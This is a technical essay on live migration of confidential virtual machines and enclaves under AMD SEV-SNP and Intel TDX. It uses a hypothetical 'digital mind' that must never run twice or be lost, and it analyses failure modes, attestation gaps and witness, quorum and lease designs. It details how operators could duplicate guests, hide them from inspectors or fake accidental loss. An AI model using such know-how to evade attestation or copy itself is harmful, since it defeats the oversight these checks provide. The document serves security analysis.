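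A guest's attestation report contains the guest's policy, the guest's report ID and the report ID of its migration agent. The agent's ID does not show what code the agent runs, so an inspector also needs the agent's own report, with a matching ID and a measurement of the agent's code. AMD counts the agent as part of the guest's trusted computing base and advises anyone who checks a guest to check its agent too. After a move, the guest has a new agent with a new ID, so the inspector has to repeat the check.

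### What the firmware gives the agent

In the faulty server example, an ordinary move would go as follows:

1. The host tells the firmware to swap out all of the mind's memory. The firmware encrypts each page with a key that belongs to the guest, called the offline encryption key, and the host stores the encrypted pages.
2. The host asks the agent to request an export. The firmware checks that the agent's report ID matches the one recorded for the guest.
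3. The firmware sends the agent the guest's context through an encrypted channel. The context is less than a kilobyte of data, but it includes the offline encryption key, the root key, the policy and the guest's measurement.
4. The firmware makes the guest unable to run on the source.
5. The agent sends the context to an agent on the destination. AMD leaves the method, and all of its security, "outside the scope" of the specification.
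6. The destination's host creates an empty guest, and the agent there asks the firmware to import the context into it. The host then swaps the memory back in and starts the guest.

The context also protects the memory against rollback. The firmware creates an entry with an authentication tag for every page it swaps out. The host then swaps out the pages that hold these entries, which creates further entries, until a single root entry covers everything below it. This root entry goes into the context. If the host later supplies an old version of any page, the tags do not match and the firmware rejects the page.

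This kind of move can require a long pause, because the host must swap out all of the guest's memory before the export. The host could shorten the pause by starting the guest on the destination before all of its pages have returned.

### The firmware does not prevent a second import

The firmware stops the source in the move above, but it does not stop anyone from importing the same export twice. Before an import, the destination's firmware checks that the host has supplied a valid, empty guest and that the incoming context contains a root entry. AMD lists no check for an earlier import of that context, whether on the same machine or another.

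Suppose the agent on the faulty server sends the mind's context to agents on machines B and C, and the host gives both machines the same encrypted pages. Both machines have the right key and root entry, so they accept the pages. Two minds then start from the same state, even though the firmware on all three machines has followed the specification.

Ensuring that only one copy runs therefore depends on the agent's code. In TDX, the module's start and abort tokens determine whether the source or the destination may run. AMD's firmware has no comparable exchange between the two machines and leaves everything after the export to the agents.

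To prevent a duplicate, the agents would have to do at least the following:

- **Check the destination.** The source's agent must attest the other agent, accept only approved code, and make sure that the destination's firmware is up to date.
- **Send each context to one destination.** If the first destination fails, the agent must not choose another until it knows that the first can never start the guest.
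- **Import each context once.** The receiving agent must reject a repeated message and must not import one context into two guests on its own machine.
- **Delete the context afterwards.** The host may still have the encrypted pages, so a kept context is as dangerous as a session key that a MigTD fails to delete.
- **Keep the keys secret.** The agent has the offline encryption key, so it could also give the operator the mind's memory in readable form.
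- **Remember what it has done.** If the agent saves contexts to disk to survive a restart, it also needs a rollback-proof record of which ones it has used. An outside party could keep the record.

The second rule is hard to follow because AMD defines no way to reverse an export. If the destination breaks down, the agent can recover the guest only by importing the context again, either on another machine or into a new, empty guest on the source. A dishonest agent would use the same command to duplicate a mind.

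An agent could also do subtler damage by altering the guest's context. AMD warns hosts that they must trust the agent not to change a flag that controls which signing key the guest may use. The import rules list no check that would protect the other fields either, so a dishonest agent could apparently change the guest's recorded measurement or turn on the permission that lets the host decrypt the guest's memory for debugging. An inspector who checked the guest's report but not the agent's could then approve a program that was not what it appeared to be.

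### Guests that help to move themselves

AMD offers a second kind of move, meant to be faster, in which the guest sends its own memory. The guest must include a small migration program, which the firmware measures separately at launch. The destination's host first starts only this program. The firmware there checks that the program's measurement matches the one in the incoming context, then replaces the program's context with the guest's. The migration program rebuilds the guest from the pages that the source sends.

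The source has to keep running to send those pages, so the firmware does not stop it at export. AMD writes that the migration software inside the guest "is expected to make itself not runnable" when it has finished, but the firmware does not enforce this. The export also leaves out the root entry, so the guest's own software has to protect the memory from being changed or replaced with old pages in transit.

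A guest can also move without an agent. The specification's detailed rules let such a guest export itself and include a special command to import it, which contradicts another passage under which a guest without an agent cannot be exported. Only software at the guest's most privileged level may request such a move.

| | Agent moves the guest | Agent and guest cooperate | Guest moves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
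| Who requests the export | Agent | Agent | Guest |
| Who sends the memory | Host, as encrypted pages | Guest | Guest |
| Can the source still run after the export? | No | Yes, until its own software stops it | Yes, until its own software stops it |
| Does the firmware check for an earlier import? | No | No | No |

Turning off bit 18 forbids a migration agent, but it does not make a guest immovable, because AMD lists no policy check that would stop a guest without an agent from exporting itself. An inspector would also have to read the mind's own privileged software and confirm that it never requests an export. A mind that passed both checks could not be copied through these commands, but it also could not use them to leave a faulty server.

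### The formal analysis

Paradžik and colleagues at the University of Zagreb tested the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within a given model. They wrote 43 rules describing how the guest, its owner, the agent and the firmware behave. The attacker in the model controls the hypervisor and the network, can issue commands in any order, and can take over guests and extract keys. They assumed the cryptography was perfect, except that the attacker can exploit a key used twice with the same counter value.

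The model covers launch, attestation, key derivation, swapping and migration by an agent. It allows each guest at most two moves and leaves out firmware updates and guest-assisted migration, the kind in which the source keeps running. The researchers checked 114 properties in about six hours of computing. Most were technical steps or tests that the model worked, and 42 concerned security:

| Type of property | Number | Example | Failed |
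|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 13 | The attacker cannot learn a guest's keys without first compromising a component that has them | 0 |
| Authentication | 18 | A message that the firmware receives came from a guest on the same machine | 4 |
| Freshness | 5 | A guest never uses the same key and counter for two messages | 0 |
| Attestation | 6 | A report describes the machine on which the guest requested it | 1 |

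These results are encouraging for most uses of SEV-SNP, but they do not show that a guest has only one copy. The model assumes that the channel between two agents delivers each message exactly once. When the researchers let the attacker replay a message, Tamarin found an attack.

The attack exploits the encrypted channel between a guest and the firmware. Each message is encrypted with a secret key and a counter, and both move with the guest. If two machines import the same context, both copies continue with the same key from the same counter value. Encrypting different messages with the same key and counter value can reveal their contents, and in the model the attacker also obtains the key. An operator with that key could pose as the mind to the firmware and request its sealing keys. A migration agent that allows both imports could therefore expose the mind's secrets as well as duplicate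 it.

### Messages that work on any machine

All five failures happen because the communication key moves with the guest, so nothing ties a message to the machine where the guest wrote it.

Suppose the mind is running on machine A, which has outdated firmware, and requests an attestation report. The host holds the request back, moves the mind to machine B, and delivers the request there. B's firmware writes a report with B's chip number and its up-to-date firmware version. An inspector would conclude from the report that the mind was on B when it made the request, although it was still on A. The researchers proved only that a genuine guest on some machine made the request.

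A simpler attack would work even if every message were tied to one machine. The operator could keep the mind on A and move it to B briefly whenever an inspector was due to ask for a report. Paradžik and colleagues call this a back-and-forth attack. It matters for a one-copy rule because A's old firmware might have a known flaw that lets the operator extract the mind, while every report comes from B, which doesn't have the flaw.

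The agent could prevent this by refusing to move a guest between machines with different firmware versions. When the researchers added that rule to their model, the attack disappeared. In practice, though, an agent would have to allow moves to newer firmware.

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, suggested slight changes to the design that would let third parties detect a move to a vulnerable machine. In the final version, Paradžik and colleagues consider giving the guest a new communication key after every move, which would tie its messages to one machine. They are reluctant to recommend this because it would require changing pages inside the guest at each import, and they see no clear way to do that without a reboot. Instead, they ask AMD to specify which migration policy an agent must enforce, and to warn that the chip number and firmware version in a report depend on the agent's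 behaviour. They also suggest that reports list the machines on which the guest may run.

According to AMD's import rules, the firmware already gives a guest a new report ID each time it arrives on a machine. An inspector who compares two reports and finds different IDs should know that the guest has moved, including in a back-and-forth attack. But legitimate moves change the ID too, and the inspector would not learn where the guest had been. The ID also would not reveal a duplicate, and neither would a TDX report.

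The researchers reported their findings to AMD but did not try the attacks on real machines, because no open-source hypervisor could migrate SEV-SNP guests at the time.

### Building migration into Linux

AMD was working on that missing software. At the 2024 KVM Forum, a conference for developers of Linux virtualisation, Gupta's *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* described two designs for KVM and QEMU, the program that manages virtual machines on top of KVM.

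The host cannot read a sealed guest's memory, so both designs copy it from inside the guest's own protected context, on extra virtual processors. These would run a small trusted program called a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which has more privileges than the guest's operating system. The host would track which pages had changed, and the SVSM would package them for transfer. Gu and colleagues' control thread did a similar job inside an SGX enclave.

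The designs differ in where the extra processors belong:

- **Mirror machine.** The host creates a temporary second virtual machine that shares the guest's memory and exists only to carry out the migration. It can add more processors to speed up the transfer. Cloud companies could also account for the work separately from the customer's own use.
- **Shadow processors.** The host adds the extra processors to the guest itself, so it does not need a second virtual machine.

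The mirror machine shares the guest's memory and runs only the migration code, so it does not duplicate the program. But sharing memory was the main obstacle to this design. Linux keeps a sealed guest's private memory in a structure called guest_memfd, which in 2024 belonged to only one virtual machine. Developers would have to let two virtual machines share it and make the shared memory work with post-copy migration, in which the guest starts on the destination before all of its pages arrive.

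Shadow processors avoid that problem, but their identification numbers must not clash with those of the guest's normal processors. Gupta listed the code for running QEMU's migration threads on shadow processors as finished and the support for separate identification numbers as still to do.

Either design still needed a way for the two sides to attest each other, exchange keys, transfer the processors' state, protect the data in transit and check the result at the end. Gupta also proposed common interfaces for AMD's and other vendors' confidential virtual machines. The list of remaining work has no separate task for permanently disabling the source. Trusted software inside the guest would do the copying, as in AMD's guest-assisted moves, so an inspector would want to know what stops the source after the last page has been sent.

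AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026), revised in March, defines how a guest's operating system communicates with the SVSM. The revision added two sets of commands, neither for migration. That does not rule out migration support, because the host could start a move without involving the guest's operating system. It is unclear from public documents whether Linux had merged SEV-SNP migration by late 2026, or whether any cloud company had deployed it using a private hypervisor and its own agent.

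## When a machine or the network fails during the handover

AMD leaves recovery from a failed move to whoever writes the migration agent. Intel's TDX protocol has fixed rules, so we can work out what each failure does to the program. In most cases the program survives, or is lost only because the machine it was running on has crashed. But in a few cases the move itself causes the loss. Intel's rules allow this because any rule that always rescued the program could also create a duplicate.

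### Tracing the failures through one move

Suppose an honest operator moves the digital mind from the faulty server to a healthy one, and nobody has a backup. If a machine crashes, it loses everything in its sealed memory. If the network breaks, both machines keep running but can't exchange messages. The table shows how many instances can run after each failure and whether the mind's current state can be recovered. It assumes that all the memory reaches the destination before the start token does, except where the host starts the mind early.

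| Stage of the move | Source crashes | Destination crashes | Network breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 0, lost | 1, source keeps running | 1, source keeps running |
| Paused, no start token yet | 0, lost | 1, source resumes | 1, source resumes |
| Start token made but not delivered | 0, lost unless the token has already left | 0, source frozen for good | 0 until the network returns, then 1 |
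| Token delivered, destination not committed | 1, destination can start | 0, source frozen for good | 1, destination can start |
| Committed, some pages still on the source | 1 until it needs a missing page, then lost | 0, lost | 1, but it may have to wait for missing pages |
| Committed, all pages delivered | 1, destination keeps running | 0, lost | 1, destination keeps running |

Until the source makes the start token, the host can cancel the move, so the mind loses only some time if the destination crashes or the network fails. A source crash before then is fatal, even if the destination already has 99% of the memory, because nothing else can make the token. Ordinary virtual machines have the same weakness. *V-Recover* (Fernando, Terner and colleagues) explains that when memory moves before the program does, a source failure destroys the virtual machine but a destination or network failure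 does not.

The worst case for TDX is a destination crash between the start token and commitment. The source still has the mind's whole memory and a working module, but it can resume only with an abort token from the destination. The crash erased the destination's session keys, so restarting that machine doesn't help. The host can't send the mind to a third machine either. Under Intel's state rules, a new migration can begin only from a TD that is allowed to run, and the MigTD can't give the source a new key while the source's copy is in POST_EXPORT. The host can keep the frozen copy or delete it, but no step in the protocol would let the mind run again from it.

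A broken network is less serious, because the host can store a token and deliver it later or by another route. If the destination already has the start token and all the memory, it can commit without contacting the source. Otherwise the mind stays frozen, and both machines have to stay powered, until the connection returns. Either machine may then end up running it.

### When the program is split between two machines

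Post-copy migration starts the mind on the destination before all its pages have arrived, so a crash of either machine can destroy the mind. The destination has the newest processor state and any pages changed since the start, while the source has the only copy of the pages not yet sent. QEMU's *Postcopy*, which documents this method for ordinary virtual machines, warns that the guest is lost if either side fails.

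If only the network fails, each machine still has its part of the virtual machine. QEMU pauses the virtual machine on both sides and has a recovery procedure to continue the transfer. In TDX, the destination can run until it needs a missing page, then has to wait. The source's host can keep encrypted copies of the pages it has sent until the destination confirms them, or have the module export them again.

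Copies of the encrypted pages on a third machine would also protect against a source crash, because the destination's module has the key to read them. They wouldn't help after a destination crash, which destroys that key and everything the mind has done since it started there. Programs that use TDX Connect avoid this period because they can't use post-copy.

Developers of ordinary migration software have also had to decide when a paused source may safely resume. *migration* (Marcin), a proposed set of changes to QEMU, describes a source that "stays paused indefinitely with no way of recovery" if the destination crashes while loading device data. The proposal adds a state in which the destination has certainly not started, so the source can resume. Denemark (2022), in *qemu*, made a similar change to libvirt, which manages virtual machines. The source may resume if libvirt has not yet sent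 the destination its final command, because the destination's processors cannot start without it.

That works because the source can trust libvirt. In TDX, the host runs the management software, so a malicious host could start the destination and then report that it had not started.

### The two generals problem

Under a different protocol, the MigTD could keep the session key and make the missing abort token itself, since the same key both makes and checks abort tokens. But before using the token to unfreeze the mind, it would have to confirm that the destination had crashed before starting the mind. A lack of reply would not confirm this, because a destination that is running the mind behind a broken network can't reply either.

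This is a version of the two generals problem, also called the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, it loses. Their generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

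General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B now needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. The receiver of each confirmation learns that the previous message arrived, but the sender doesn't know whether the confirmation did.

In a handover, the source's "attack" is to stop for good and the destination's is to start. If only the destination acts, there are two running minds. If only the source acts, there are none. Halpern and Moses's proof carries over:

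1. Suppose a protocol guarantees that both machines act or neither does, whichever messages get lost. Take the successful handover that needs the fewest delivered messages.
2. The sender of the last message acts without knowing whether it arrived, so it would also act if the message were lost.
3. The protocol guarantees that both machines act together, so the receiver would also have to act without that message.
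4. The handover would then succeed with one message fewer, which contradicts the assumption that it already used the fewest.

Only a handover that needs no messages would avoid this problem, but the destination can't start an enclave or virtual machine it has never received. Adding more confirmations to a migration protocol therefore only changes which message matters most.

The time limit is essential to the problem. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) defines the problem as coordinating an action within a bounded time over an unreliable channel, and calls it the first distributed problem proved unsolvable. A protocol can rule out a duplicate if one side may wait forever. TDX does this by letting the source wait for an abort token that may never come.

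### Waiting for a decision that may never come

Databases have a similar problem when one transaction changes records on several machines. For example, a bank transfer must not take money from one account without adding it to the other. The usual solution is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe as follows:

1. Each machine does its part of the work and tells a coordinator that it is prepared. After that, it can no longer cancel on its own.
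2. Once every machine is prepared, the coordinator decides to commit and tells them all. If one machine does not answer in time, the coordinator cancels the transaction for everyone.

If the coordinator fails after every machine has reported that it is prepared, the others can't determine whether the coordinator committed or cancelled. Either action could contradict its decision, so they have to wait until somebody repairs the coordinator.

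A TDX source that has made its start token is in the same position as a prepared machine. The destination acts as the coordinator because it decides whether to commit or abort.

Gray and Lamport, however, assume that a failed machine keeps its state because it has written its decisions to disk, so a repaired database coordinator can read its own record and reply to the others. A TDX destination loses its keys and its record of the move when it crashes, so the source waits forever.

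Intel could in principle shorten the wait by having the destination's module record each commitment in storage that the host cannot roll back, which the SGX designs lacked. After a crash, the module could check the record, and if it had never committed, the source could resume. This wouldn't help if the destination had already committed, or if the destination machine never worked again.

Proof that the destination had restarted would not be enough. The operator could start the mind there, move it on to a third machine, restart the destination, and then use the proof to wake the source. The mind would then be running on both the source and the third machine.

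### A duplicate or a loss

Gray and Lamport distinguish between safety, which concerns what is allowed to happen, and liveness, which concerns what must happen. "At most one copy runs" is a safety requirement, and "some copy eventually runs" is a liveness requirement. They cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson that no deterministic protocol can guarantee both agreement and progress if there is no limit on how long messages may take and even one machine may fail.

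For two machines with no outside help, the choice comes down to what a silent destination means for the source:

| What the source does after a long silence | If the destination is dead | If the destination is running the program |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes | The program survives | There are two copies |
| Stays frozen | The program is lost | There is one copy |

The source can't detect which column applies, so the designer has to choose a row in advance. Gu and colleagues chose the second row for SGX, as Intel did for TDX. Alder and colleagues' recovery rule lets the source choose another destination after an error, and it has the same risk as the first row when a confirmation goes missing.

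V-Recover, Fernando and colleagues' system for ordinary virtual machines, can rescue the program more often. During post-copy, the destination regularly sends its changes to a checkpoint server. If the destination fails or becomes unreachable, the source restores the latest checkpoint and continues. To prevent a duplicate after a network failure, Fernando and colleagues assume that the source can still reach the checkpoint server but the destination cannot, for example because the server is in the source's rack. In the digital mind example, an inspector could not rely on that assumption because the operator arranges the racks and cables.

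V-Recover also holds back the virtual machine's outgoing messages until the checkpoint server has the matching state, so after a network failure the outside world never receives anything from a destination that the source has replaced. But the destination could keep computing until somebody stopped it. That would be harmless for a payment program, since none of its payments would get out, but a digital mind would then be running twice, even if nobody could hear from the second copy.

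There is a good argument for Intel's choice when the program is a mind. If a payment program runs twice, somebody can delete one copy and correct the accounts. Deleting a duplicate mind might be a serious wrong, so the mistake has no easy remedy. A loss is also irreversible without a backup. The operator can prepare for a loss by keeping one, but the backup is another possible source of duplicates.

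### A hostile host can cause the loss

TDX does not guarantee availability, as Swidowski and colleagues note, so a hostile host can deliberately cause a loss. The host could wait for the start token and then delete the destination's copy without requesting an abort token. The source would stay frozen forever, even though every component had followed its rules.

The ability to cause a loss during the move gives the operator little new power, since it could always have switched off the server. But the move does give the operator an excuse, because a deliberate loss looks like an accident that the protocol is known to allow.

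The estimates below therefore assume an operator who wants the mind to survive.

### How many programs would be lost

Migration causes only some of the losses in the table. If the source crashes before it makes the start token, the mind is lost, but it would have been lost without a migration too, because a program with no backup is lost whenever its machine crashes. The same is true if the destination crashes after the move, when the mind runs on that machine.

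The added risk comes from the period when the program needs both machines. It begins when the source makes the start token and ends when the destination has the token and all of the memory. During that time a second machine can also destroy the program. If this period lasts w seconds and a machine fails on average once every T seconds, the added chance of a loss per move is about

w / T

Suppose the period lasts two seconds and each machine fails once in three years, which is about 94.7 million seconds. The chance of a loss is then 2 / 94.7 million per move, or about 2 in 100 million. A million minds that each moved once a week would make 52 million moves and lose about one mind a year.

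The same million minds, each on its own server, would suffer about 333,000 ordinary crashes a year, and without backups each crash would destroy a mind. An operator worried about the minds' survival should deal with ordinary crashes first, since they are roughly 300,000 times as common as losses caused by the handover.

The result depends heavily on how long the program needs both machines. Fernando and colleagues report that migrating an ordinary virtual machine takes from a few seconds to several minutes. With post-copy, the program can be in danger for much of that time because it needs both machines.

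| Time when both machines are needed | Added losses per 100 million moves | Added losses per year for a million minds moving weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| 80 seconds, enough to send 1 TB at 100 Gb/s | 85 | 44 |
| 5 minutes | 317 | 165 |

An operator who sends all the memory first can keep the number near or below the figure in the top row, but programs that change their memory quickly will pause for longer.

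Ordinary virtual machines already move on the scale of the hypothetical million minds. Fernando and colleagues cite more than a million migrations a month in Google's production systems. With a two-second period and the same failure rate, that many moves would cause about one added loss every four years.

Network failures increase the risk indirectly. If the connection breaks just after the source makes the start token and stays down for an hour, the mind needs both machines for that hour, which adds about a 1 in 26,000 chance of a loss. A second network route for the token could reduce this risk.

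The largest uncertainty is software. The calculation treats crashes as random events unrelated to the move, but moving a program runs code that is otherwise idle. In Marcin's example, the destination could crash because of the data it was loading. If a bug crashed the destination at the wrong moment in one of every million moves, there would be another 52 losses a year among the million minds, far more than hardware failures would cause with a two-second period. That rate is also invented, and the real one would depend on the hypervisor and TDX module.

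### What an inspector would see

An outside inspector can ask the mind for an attestation report, but the request and the answer both go through the host. A successful live move should cause only a short silence, since Intel expects the pause to be brief enough for network connections to survive. One failed request is not evidence that anything is wrong, because the mind may have created a report on the source and then moved before the source's hardware signed it. The destination cannot verify that report, so the mind's software has to try again.

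After a failure, the inspector could see the following:

| What happened | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|
| The host cancelled the move and the source resumed | A silence, then a report from the source |
| The network failed and later recovered | A longer silence, then a report from either machine |
| A crash destroyed the mind | Silence |
| The destination crashed and left the source frozen | Silence |
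| The operator is running the mind on the destination but blocking its messages | Silence |

Under Halpern and Moses's definition, a processor knows a fact only if the fact is true in every situation that looks the same to that processor. The definition also applies to an inspector, who cannot know whether a mind has vanished or been hidden because the two look the same from outside. An attestation report can prove that a mind is running, but a mind may still be running when there is no report.

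The protocol's own messages don't solve this. An abort token signals to the source's module that the destination's copy will never run, but the inspector can't check the token without the session key, and anyone who has that key could also forge a token. The source's host could say that its copy is frozen, but a frozen TD can't run, so it can't produce a report to confirm this. Even if the source is frozen, that would fit both explanations, because the source also stays frozen after a successful move.

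An unusual number of failures might reveal a dishonest operator. If about one handover loss is expected each year, five or more would happen by chance in only about 1 year in 180. But hiding a single mind would add only one loss, which would not stand out. The operator could also blame an ordinary crash instead of a failed move, and one false report would be impossible to notice among 333,000 real ones.

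The uncertainty matters most when the operator asks to replace the missing mind from a backup. Refusing would make the loss permanent if the mind is gone, but agreeing would create a second copy if the operator has hidden the original. Visiting both machines might settle the matter, but only if the mind had not already moved to a third.

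## Letting a third party decide which machine may run

If one of the two machines in a move stops answering, the other can't tell whether it has crashed, so every recovery rule risks either duplicating the program or losing it. A third party, called a witness, can often remove the need to choose between these risks. The witness, which can be a single server or a group of replicas, records which machine may run the program, and each machine needs its permission to start or resume. In the digital mind example, the inspector could run the witness alone or share the job with other organisations that don't depend on the operator.

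### Services that hold the key

The simplest witness holds the key to the encrypted program. The key service in CTR does this and releases the key to only one destination.

*TEEnder* (Guerreiro, Moura and Silva, 2020) uses hardware security modules, dedicated devices that generate and guard keys. The module encrypts an enclave's data on the source and decrypts it for the destination. This made migration faster for large enclaves and for several moves at once. It also doesn't depend on remote attestation, so a forged attestation report would not be enough to obtain the data.

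However, somebody has to set up the module. In *I Can't Escape Myself*, Andrade, Silva and Correia point out that the module has access to the keys that protect the data, and that the design assumes no attacker is present during setup. If the mind's operator did the setup, the module would be no more trustworthy than the operator. Nakatsuka and colleagues note that ordinary cloud servers don't include such modules.

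A service that protects a key well may still release it too often. If a module decrypts the same saved program for two machines, it creates a fork. A key service alone also doesn't prevent the rollback attack that Alder and colleagues describe. The third party therefore needs to record what it has already allowed.

*ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) describes a key service with such a record. For each program, the service stores the secret key, a hash of the code, the owner's limit on running enclaves, and a list of the enclaves with their status. Before releasing the key to a new enclave, it attests the enclave's code and checks that the number already running is below the limit. An enclave that the cloud has promised to shut down still counts toward the limit for a while, because the service can't tell whether the enclave has stopped or the host is blocking its messages.

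The service runs in enclaves and keeps its list on 2f + 1 storage machines, of which an attacker may control up to f. With a limit of one, it could act as a witness for the mind. It gives keys to new enclaves but doesn't transfer a running program's memory, so Nakatsuka and colleagues suggest combining it with CTR.

### Counters and ledgers on other machines

A witness can also keep a counter instead of a key. In *ROTE* (2017), Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues store each enclave's counter on a group of other SGX machines. An update takes two rounds of messages:

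1. The enclave's machine raises the counter and sends the signed value to the group.
2. Each member stores the value and sends back an echo.
3. The machine checks the echoes and returns them to the members, which confirm that they match.
4. The machine accepts the new state and seals it to disk.

After a restart, a machine using ROTE retrieves the counter from the group and rejects any saved state with a lower number. Updating the counter takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network, compared with 80 to 250 milliseconds for SGX's own counters. Those counters also wore out after about 1.05 million writes, which a program saving its state every 250 milliseconds would reach in three days. An attacker would have to reset the whole group to roll back a protected program.

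A counter identifies the newest saved state but not the machine that may use it. If a failed move leaves two machines with the same identity, both can read the same value and continue running.

A ledger can prevent this. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a service that keeps an append-only list of records. A program that adds a record must state the position it expects the record to take. Nimble is designed to detect outdated data, but the same rule could decide which machine may run after a move. Suppose the next free position is 58. The destination tries to write "the destination may run" there, while the source tries to write "the source may resume". Only one record can take position 58, and the machine whose record is rejected has to stay frozen.

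Nimble keeps the records as ledgers in ordinary cloud storage. Small trusted programs called endorsers hold the latest entry of each ledger in sealed memory and have no command for going back to an earlier one. To read a ledger, a program sends a random number, and a majority of the endorsers must sign it together with the latest entry. The host can't answer with an old signature, because that signature would cover a different number.

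The service works on SGX and SEV-SNP and keeps running if a minority of the endorsers crash. With endorsers in different availability zones (separate data centres in one region), a request took less than 3.2 milliseconds when the records were in memory. Writing them to Microsoft's Azure Table storage took about 30 milliseconds. Either delay would hardly matter for a move that already pauses the program for a second.

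### A vote among five members

Suppose the witness for the mind has five members, and a machine needs three votes to run the mind. In each move, each member votes for only one machine and records its vote before sending it. The network breaks after the source has frozen the mind and sent everything to the destination. The destination then requests permission to start, and the source requests permission to resume.

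| Members the source can reach | Members the destination can reach | Members neither can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | The destination starts the mind |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | The source resumes it |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | The mind stays frozen on both machines |

Any two groups of three members out of five share at least one member, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. That member votes only once, so the source and the destination can't both get three votes. In the last row neither machine wins, but both still hold the mind's memory, and the vote can finish once the network recovers.

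The witness could also help in TDX's worst case, where the destination crashes after the source has made the start token but before the destination commits. If the destination had to collect three votes before committing, the members would have a record of whether it had collected them. If it had not, they could vote for the source, and the mind would survive. Intel's module would have to accept those votes in place of an abort token, which the current protocol does not allow.

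A repeated vote could choose the source after the destination has already won, because the destination may have received three votes even though some of the replies never arrived. Before a new round, the members taking part must therefore report their earlier votes, and the new round must keep any choice that might already have won. Any three members include at least one who voted for the earlier winner, so the witness can't lose that choice.

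### Members that lie or forget

One dishonest member can defeat a five-member witness that needs three votes. Members 1 and 2 vote for the source, members 4 and 5 vote for the destination, and member 3 votes for both. Each machine then has three valid votes, so both copies run.

Requiring more votes makes the groups overlap by more members. If a witness has n members and needs q votes, any two winning groups share at least 2q − n members. To prevent a duplicate, at least one of the shared members has to be honest. A higher q also means that fewer members can be unavailable. If f members may lie and u may be silent, these conditions give the formula that Matetic and colleagues use for ROTE:

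n = f + 2u + 1

The table applies it to five members. The last column assumes that each member is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Votes needed | Members that may be silent | Members that may lie without causing a duplicate | Time per year with too few members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 hours |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 18 days |

A dishonest member can also refuse to vote. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, explains that a witness that must keep working despite f dishonest members therefore needs 3f + 1 members. Tolerating one dishonest member takes four members, and tolerating two takes seven. If the operator ran two of the five members, a four-vote rule would stop it from authorising a second mind, but the operator could still block every move by switching off both of its members.

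Running each member inside an enclave prevents its owner from changing its code, but the owner can still make it forget by rolling back its stored data, as Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman note in *TEE Is Not a Healer*. Member 3 could vote for the destination, restart without any record of that vote, and then vote for the source while still following its code. Decentralized Thoughts shows that tolerating members who can forget in this way is as hard as tolerating members who lie, and requires the same minimum of 3f + 1 members.

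The blog also describes a way to return to 2f + 1. Each member creates a new signing key whenever it starts, so the others don't recognise a restarted member until they agree to admit it. In a five-member witness, two members can restart at once and rejoin safely. If three restart together, the remaining two can't authorise anything, and someone outside the group has to rebuild it. That person could also authorise a duplicate, so the members should not share a building or a power supply, which would make simultaneous restarts more likely. Preferably, they should also use different makes of processor, because one hardware flaw could compromise every member with the same chip.

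### Permission that runs out

A vote decides which machine may start next but doesn't stop a machine that is already running. If the source disappears from the network while the mind is running on it, the members can't safely authorise a replacement, because the mind may still be running there.

A lease solves this by limiting how long the permission lasts. The program has to renew its lease regularly and stop if it can't. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) mentions limiting the number of running enclaves as one use for leases. Its main safety rule is that a lease must never expire for the granter before it expires for the holder.

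Suppose the mind has a 60-second lease and every clock may run up to 1% fast or slow. If the mind and the witness each waited for their own clock to show 60 seconds, a mind with a slow clock would stop after 60.6 seconds, while a witness with a fast clock would authorise another machine after 59.4. Two minds could then run at the same time for 1.2 seconds. To prevent this, the mind has to stop before its clock shows 60 seconds, and the witness has to wait until its clock shows more than 60.

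| Event | Time shown on that side's clock | Real time if the clock is fast | Real time if the clock is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind stops | 59.4 s | 58.8 s | 60.0 s |
| The witness may authorise another machine | 60.6 s | 60.0 s | 61.2 s |

The mind starts timing when it sends its request, and the witness starts when it grants the lease, so a slow network can only lengthen the gap between the two. The mind might normally renew every 20 seconds, so it would pause only if it lost contact with the witness for most of a minute. If the witness failed, the mind would have to freeze, but it would keep its memory as long as its machine kept running.

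The margin has to be much larger if an attacker can change the clocks. When Trach and colleagues let an attacker speed up or slow down each clock by 50%, the witness had to wait three times as long as the holder, measured on its own clock. A slowed holder's clock might show 60 seconds after 120 real seconds, when a sped-up witness's clock would show 180. If the witness's clock were slowed instead, it would take six minutes to count those 180 seconds.

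Leases also help an inspector who can't tell whether a silent mind has crashed or the operator has hidden it. A hidden mind has to contact the witness to keep running, so the witness would know about it. If the operator blocks those messages, the mind has to stop when its lease ends. The inspector could then allow a replacement without knowing what happened to the original, provided the lease really stops it.

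### A paused program can miss the end of its lease

The host can undermine a lease by pausing the program. Suppose the program checks its lease with 10 seconds left, and the host then pauses it for two minutes. Meanwhile, the witness authorises another machine. When the host resumes the original program, it continues from the instruction after the check as if its lease were still valid.

Trach and colleagues deal with this in SGX by detecting interruptions. An enclave writes a zero into the memory slot where the processor saves the enclave's position when the enclave stops. If the slot later contains another value, the enclave has been interrupted and has to renew its lease before doing anything that depends on the lease. The enclave also checks its clock's speed against the processor's random number generator, whose timing doesn't depend on the processor's adjustable speed.

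That still leaves a gap between checking the lease and acting on it. To close it, the enclave checks the lease and writes out its message in a single transaction, using a processor feature that undoes the whole transaction if an interrupt arrives before it finishes. The host can still hold back the finished message and deliver it later. If every permission has a number and every message includes it, receivers can protect themselves by rejecting messages with an older number than the latest they have seen.

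Frequent renewals slow an enclave down. If an enclave is interrupted 100 times a second and each renewal takes 3 milliseconds, it spends 30% of its time waiting. Trach and colleagues set up their test machines to keep interrupts rare, and their timer added at most 5% overhead in most cases.

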